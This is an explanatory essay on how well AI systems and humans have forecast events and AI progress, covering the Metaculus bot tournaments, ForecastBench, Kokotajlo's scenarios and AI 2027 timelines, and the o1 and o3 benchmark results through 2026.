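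Also in September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, announced a "superhuman AI forecasting bot" that it said outperformed experienced human forecasters. The announcement was a reply to the political forecaster Nate Silver, who doubted that AI would soon replace people like him.

Metaculus answered that the Center's methodology was "highly contested" and that Silver's doubts were still justified. It pointed out that possible leakage had cast doubt on many tests that used past questions. In its own ongoing live test, no bot had beaten its professional forecasters by a statistically significant margin by late September, and the professionals had beaten eight bots by a statistically significant margin.

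One bot that led the professionals at that stage ranked 40th among the bots. It had given a 1% chance to an event that happened, but the professionals had not forecast on that question, so the mistake didn't count in the comparison with them. By the end of the tournament, the professionals were ahead of all 34 bots that had answered enough of the shared questions.

Metaculus' *Q3 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2024) was the first of four quarterly contests, each with a $30,000 prize pool. Only bots could enter. Each question stayed open for 24 hours, and only a bot's last forecast counted. Metaculus paid ten Pro Forecasters, people with strong track records, to answer about 100 of the same questions. It hid their forecasts from the bots and favored questions that bots could not look up on other forecasting sites.

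The comparison uses a log score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If the bots' median forecast is b and the pros' is p, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b / p) if the event happens,

100 × ln((1 − b) / (1 − p)) if it does not.

Suppose the pros say 80% and the bots say 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about +41. If 80% is the true probability, the bots lose by about 2.6 points per question on average. Scores on individual questions vary far more than that, so it takes many questions to measure the difference in skill.

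With dozens of bots, a few would beat the pros by luck, so the organizers chose the bot team using only questions that the pros had not answered. They ranked the bots by the lower end of each one's 95% confidence interval, then tested the median forecasts of the top two, top three and so on up to ten. They compared the team that did best on those questions with the pros. They also gave less weight to related questions. For example, three questions about whether the same number would pass different thresholds counted as one and a half.

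### The two results of 2024

In the third quarter, 55 bots competed, and the procedure produced a team of nine. Metaculus reported that the team scored −11.3 against the pros on 113 shared questions. If the two teams had been equally good, a gap at least that large would have appeared about 3.6% of the time (p = 0.036).

The bots overestimated how often things happen. Events to which they gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time, an error that a simple adjustment could reduce. Their poor ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones was harder to fix. The pros' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher for events that happened than for those that did not, compared with 21 points for the bots. The bots' forecasts were also less consistent with one another. For example, the chance that the cryptocurrency market is worth over $1.5 trillion should equal the chance that it is worth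 $1.5–2 trillion plus the chance that it is worth over $2 trillion. On questions like these, the bot team's separate probabilities added up to 24% too much, compared with 2% for the pros.

Forty-four bots competed in the fourth quarter. This time the best "team" was a single bot, which the software engineer Phil Godzin built in under 40 hours. It scored −8.9 against the pros, with a p-value of 0.079. Its forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as it predicted, but the pros were much better at separating events that would happen from those that would not.

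Luck helped the bot on some questions. It gave Nvidia a 3% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company, apparently because it used a value of $1.2 trillion for Nvidia instead of $3.6 trillion. The professional forecasters, who had the right figure, gave 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, and the bot gained 124 points.

The scores don't support the organizers' headline that bots were closing the gap. The 95% interval for the score difference was −21.8 to −0.7 in the third quarter and −18.8 to 1.0 in the fourth, and the improvement of 2.4 points has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The fourth-quarter p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the bot had caught up, since the interval includes deficits much larger than the third quarter's 11.3. The comparison is also between a team of nine bots in the third quarter and a single bot in the fourth, on different questions.

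The organizers gave four bots identical prompts, which made their results a better sign of progress. The bot using o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, averaged 6.6 points relative to the other entrants. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 3.6, GPT-4o averaged 1.3, and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged −9.9. The o1-preview bot finished sixth overall. Its interval of 1 to 12.1 overlapped those of the next two, so its lead over them was uncertain. Godzin had won without o1-preview, by combining several runs of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and having the models answer related questions together.

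### From clear defeats to a statistical tie

The gap between the bots and the pros then widened. Wilson and Bash, of Metaculus, reported a score of −17.7 for the first quarter of 2025. In the second quarter it fell to −20.0, and all ten pros beat every bot. One reason was that the organizers had added multiple-choice and numerical questions, and the bots did especially badly on multiple choice.

| | All questions | 95% interval | Yes-or-no questions only |
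|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | −14.8 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | −2.5 |

On yes-or-no questions alone, the scores for the first four quarters are too close together to show a trend. The bots were probably still improving. Metaculus kept a GPT-4o bot running with only minor changes, and it fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96 as newer models entered. The pros may have improved too, through practice as a team and better AI research tools.

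In the spring of 2026, the gap between the bots and the pros nearly disappeared. Metaculus cautions that this was not proof of a tie, and the pros did better on 64% of the questions, though many of the bots' wins were larger. But the result is much stronger evidence of near-equality than the one from the fourth quarter of 2024, because its interval rules out a bot deficit of more than about five points. That interval is also less than half as wide as the one for the second quarter of 2025, which was based on a similar number of questions. This suggests that the two teams' forecasts had become more alike.

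The gap was even smaller in the summer, when the ten best bots finished 0.26 points behind the pros (p = 0.935), according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Individual pros still took the top four places. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, and the median of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions open to people and machines. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On August 20, with the summer cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first, a person was second, and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The Pro tournament is the better measure, because with so few questions and so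 many entrants, winning any one cup takes luck as well as skill.

The results have changed some skeptics' minds. In August, de Neufville judged that the best language models were close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete. He had been working with Preseen by the time he changed his view, so he was not a neutral observer.

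### ForecastBench in 2026

ForecastBench shows a similar improvement. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. At the current rate of improvement, models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

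By July 2026 several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a pipeline for searching and filtering news. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events. The p-value for a difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system but only 0.14 to 0.16 for those from Google DeepMind and xAI, so the evidence of parity is weaker for those systems.

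The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. Today's systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts for this statistically, though it concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* called the parity claim a comparison with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in this, but the objection is fair. Its complaint that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone" is weaker, because in the original study they could see and discuss one another's forecasts for roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise.

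Good Judgment also asked whether the leading systems were forecasting or just copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Copying is a concern mostly for market questions, and less for the Metaculus tournaments, whose organizers try to avoid questions with a price to copy. The near-tie in the tournaments is therefore better evidence that AI systems have caught up than results on market questions are.

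In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers the matter settled for traditional questions. He estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. He is less sure about conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Long-range questions are also largely untested. The Metaculus questions resolve within months. ForecastBench asks about dates up to ten years away, but it began in 2024, so it cannot yet score a forecast as long-range as Aschenbrenner's.

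## The AI Futures Project and the reactions to o1 and o3

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. According to his biography on the AI Futures Project blog, he had lost confidence that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had published "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario covering each year from 2022 to 2026. It is one of the few detailed long-range AI forecasts old enough to check.

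### A scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote the scenario one year at a time, treating each year's guesses as fact when he wrote the next. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he kept asking what developers would obviously do next. Once models could predict text, developers would train them to chat, then to write "notes to self" while they worked on a problem. After that, developers would organize models into groups that called on one another and checked one another's work. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and developers now call them agent frameworks. He predicted that in 2025 making models bigger would go out of fashion and developers would instead have them run longer before answering.

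*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims from the first three years:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The grader spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. Some claims were also too vague to settle. For example, the grader marked "the hype begins to fade" in 2024 as wrong, but a commenter thought it was exactly right. Other claims were precise. Kokotajlo expected the largest training run by 2024 to use about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta used about 4×10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 that year.

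Kokotajlo's forecasts about politics and society were less accurate. He expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological camps, and told Collier that he had basically missed on propaganda. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's later work and argues that it matters more now because politics will increasingly determine how AI develops. Kokotajlo also wrongly expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024 and game-playing to be an important part of how developers trained agents.

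### The nonprofit and its sequel

OpenAI had restricted what Kokotajlo could say in public, so he had never published a promised sequel about 2027 and beyond. He founded the AI Futures Project to write it. The nonprofit's first tax return, reproduced by Siviq, gives 2024 as the year of formation. The return is under the name Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. The AI Futures Project website lists this as its former name and gives the same tax number.

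*Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the AI Futures Project began in the summer of 2024. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, started volunteering in October 2024, which some accounts give as the founding date. Work on the first draft of the AI 2027 scenario began in January 2024, before the project existed, while Kokotajlo was still at OpenAI.

A scenario forecast becomes less likely to come true with every detail its authors add. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

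0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

Readers who find each step of a scenario reasonable may greatly overestimate how likely the whole scenario is. This is the conjunction fallacy, which Mowshowitz also suspected in the survey of AI researchers. A scenario also includes no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or log score for it.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, project researcher Eli Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said it is still useful to work through a specific possibility in detail. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing a story out can expose gaps in it, or show that an outcome he had dismissed follows from a series of plausible steps. It can also raise new questions, such as how chatbots would come to talk about their own nature, which he only thought to ask when he reached that part of the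 2021 scenario. These are good reasons to write scenarios, but not evidence that any particular one will happen.

The team published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, coding agents speed up AI research during 2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028, and other members of the team had later medians.

The team's forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, which the team defines as AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was December 2030. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. But in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote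 that everyone on the team now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

Their main reason for the new date was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the new date depends heavily on an uncertain number. Less than three months earlier, the team's own model, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November at less than 4%.

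### o1 and a new way to scale

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. To make a reasoning model, developers take a language model trained to predict text and train it further with reinforcement learning. They give the model problems with checkable answers, let it write out a long chain of steps, and adjust it so that chains ending in a correct answer become more likely. After many problems, the model gets better at splitting up a task, checking its work and abandoning approaches that fail.

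A model trained this way can make good use of extra test-time compute by writing a longer chain, or by trying the problem many times and submitting its most common answer. If a model is right in 40% of its attempts and its errors are scattered over many wrong answers, the most common answer among 1,000 attempts will almost always be right. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think.

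Reports in autumn 2024 suggested that larger training runs were giving smaller gains, while forecasts such as Aschenbrenner's depended on growth in compute continuing to improve models. In November, The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a journalist covering the AI industry, asked whether deep learning was hitting a wall and concluded that progress would probably continue at a slower pace. o1 mattered because it gave developers something else to scale, as Aschenbrenner had suggested in June. But a company pays for test-time compute every time someone uses the model, and it was unclear how far the gains would go.

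OpenAI's o1 scored about 78% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the science benchmark GPQA. The specialists in OpenAI's comparison scored about 70%, though other estimates of specialists' scores are nearer 80%.

### What o3 scored

On 20 December 2024, about three months after o1, OpenAI announced o3. It described the model as the result of further scaling up reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | o3 |
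|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 5% (GPT-4o) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | About 2% (best model) | About 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 78% (o1) | 88% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% (best in early December) | 72% |

ARC-AGI-1 is the puzzle benchmark that Kannegieter had used in July as evidence that language models cannot reason. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule that changes one colored grid into another, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs on the same 100 unpublished puzzles:

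| | Within the cost limit | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The costs are estimates based on the price OpenAI later set for a related model, o3-pro. A person could solve a puzzle for about $5. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the extra compute went toward more attempts rather than longer ones. The extra compute cut the error rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

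The comparison with GPT-4o makes the jump look larger than it was. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. This was within the rules, since those puzzles exist for training, but ARC Prize had no version of o3 without that training, so it could not measure how much the training helped. Cheaper systems designed for the benchmark had also done much better than GPT-4o. Brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier, and a large combination of entries from ARC Prize's contest could reach 81% on a different set of private puzzles.

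The FrontierMath result raised other doubts. The benchmark consisted of hundreds of unpublished problems written by mathematicians for Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only when OpenAI announced o3, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. About a quarter of the problems were at the level of undergraduate mathematics or the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a score of 25% did not mean that o3 could solve research problems.

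The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. The released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium in ARC Prize's tests, and about 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's. The December scores were therefore a better guide to what a laboratory could achieve with a lot of compute than to what customers could soon use.

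### The reactions

François Chollet, who had created the ARC benchmark in 2019 to measure how well AI adapts to unfamiliar tasks, called o3 "a genuine breakthrough". He believed earlier models stored millions of small programs learned from human text and retrieved whichever one fitted the prompt, but could not combine them into a new program for an unfamiliar task. He thought o3 could do this by searching through possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged which were promising.

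Chollet took o3's result on ARC as proof that enlarging GPT-4 would never have been enough and that progress depended on new ideas. But he was guessing about how o3 worked. OpenAI described it as using more of the same kind of reinforcement learning as o1, which implies a smaller break with existing methods. Either way, the result counted against the expectation that language models would stay near zero on ARC.

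Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He expected o3 to score under 30% on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, and a smart person to score over 95%. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that the released o3 scored 3%.

The Obsolete Newsletter collected other reactions on the day of the announcement. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, said the FrontierMath result was far better than his team had expected so soon. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected such a result to take more than a year. He was puzzled that o3 did so well on FrontierMath but got only 72% on SWE-bench Verified, since far more people could beat it at programming than at mathematics. AI's abilities were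 still uneven in 2026, when it solved famous open problems in mathematics but struggled with open-ended research.

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, conceded that o3 was the most expensive model yet to run, but expected prices to fall. Prices did fall, and in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

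### Forecasts before and after o3

In early 2025, according to Wiblin (2026), the host of a podcast about AI, short timelines "swept the AI world" after o1 and o3, and sentiment reversed later that year. Dated forecasts from the AI Futures team show a less tidy picture. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists each member's median date for AGI:

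| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | n/a | 2035 |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | n/a |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Neither man gives o3 as a reason for changing his date. Lifland moved to 2032 in December because of early results from the team's timelines model and higher scores than he had expected on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. In the two months after the o3 announcement, Kokotajlo moved his date further into the future. He credited an argument about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work, and suspected that the slowdown in gains from larger training runs had also influenced him. He had already expected AGI in 2027, so o3 may have been roughly in line with his expectations.

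A survey by AI Digest, a website that Lifland co-founded, gives a better before-and-after comparison. It asked people to predict AI benchmark scores and revenue for the end of 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. Of the 413 respondents, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the later forecasts were generally more bullish. The two groups were not random samples, so the later respondents may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

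Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. This accuracy is less impressive because two-thirds of the respondents had already seen the best score jump from 2% to about 25%. Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, forecasting 88% when the result was 81%. They expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn.

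AI researchers were far more cautious. Over 1,000 of them answered another round of the AI Impacts survey in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was about 2054, four years later than in the 2023 survey.

### The benchmarks in late 2026

The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. In 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". Epoch AI added an even harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best score on it was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

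The released o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar interactive environment. At launch, people could solve every environment, and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Chollet's test for AGI is still unmet if AI needs special arrangements to match people, but new puzzles now stay difficult for far less than the five years that ARC-AGI-1 lasted.

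In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier predictions. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and readers could have corrected for this by assuming that anything promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

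Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. This was more bullish than most forecasts, but AI passed it a year early. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He blamed this partly on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He had often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued on the new one.

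"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. The respondents to AI Digest's survey were close on FrontierMath and too optimistic about programming, and Todd himself puts actual progress at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Forecasters also predicted the wider economy better than they predicted benchmarks. Most, including Todd, expected that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't.
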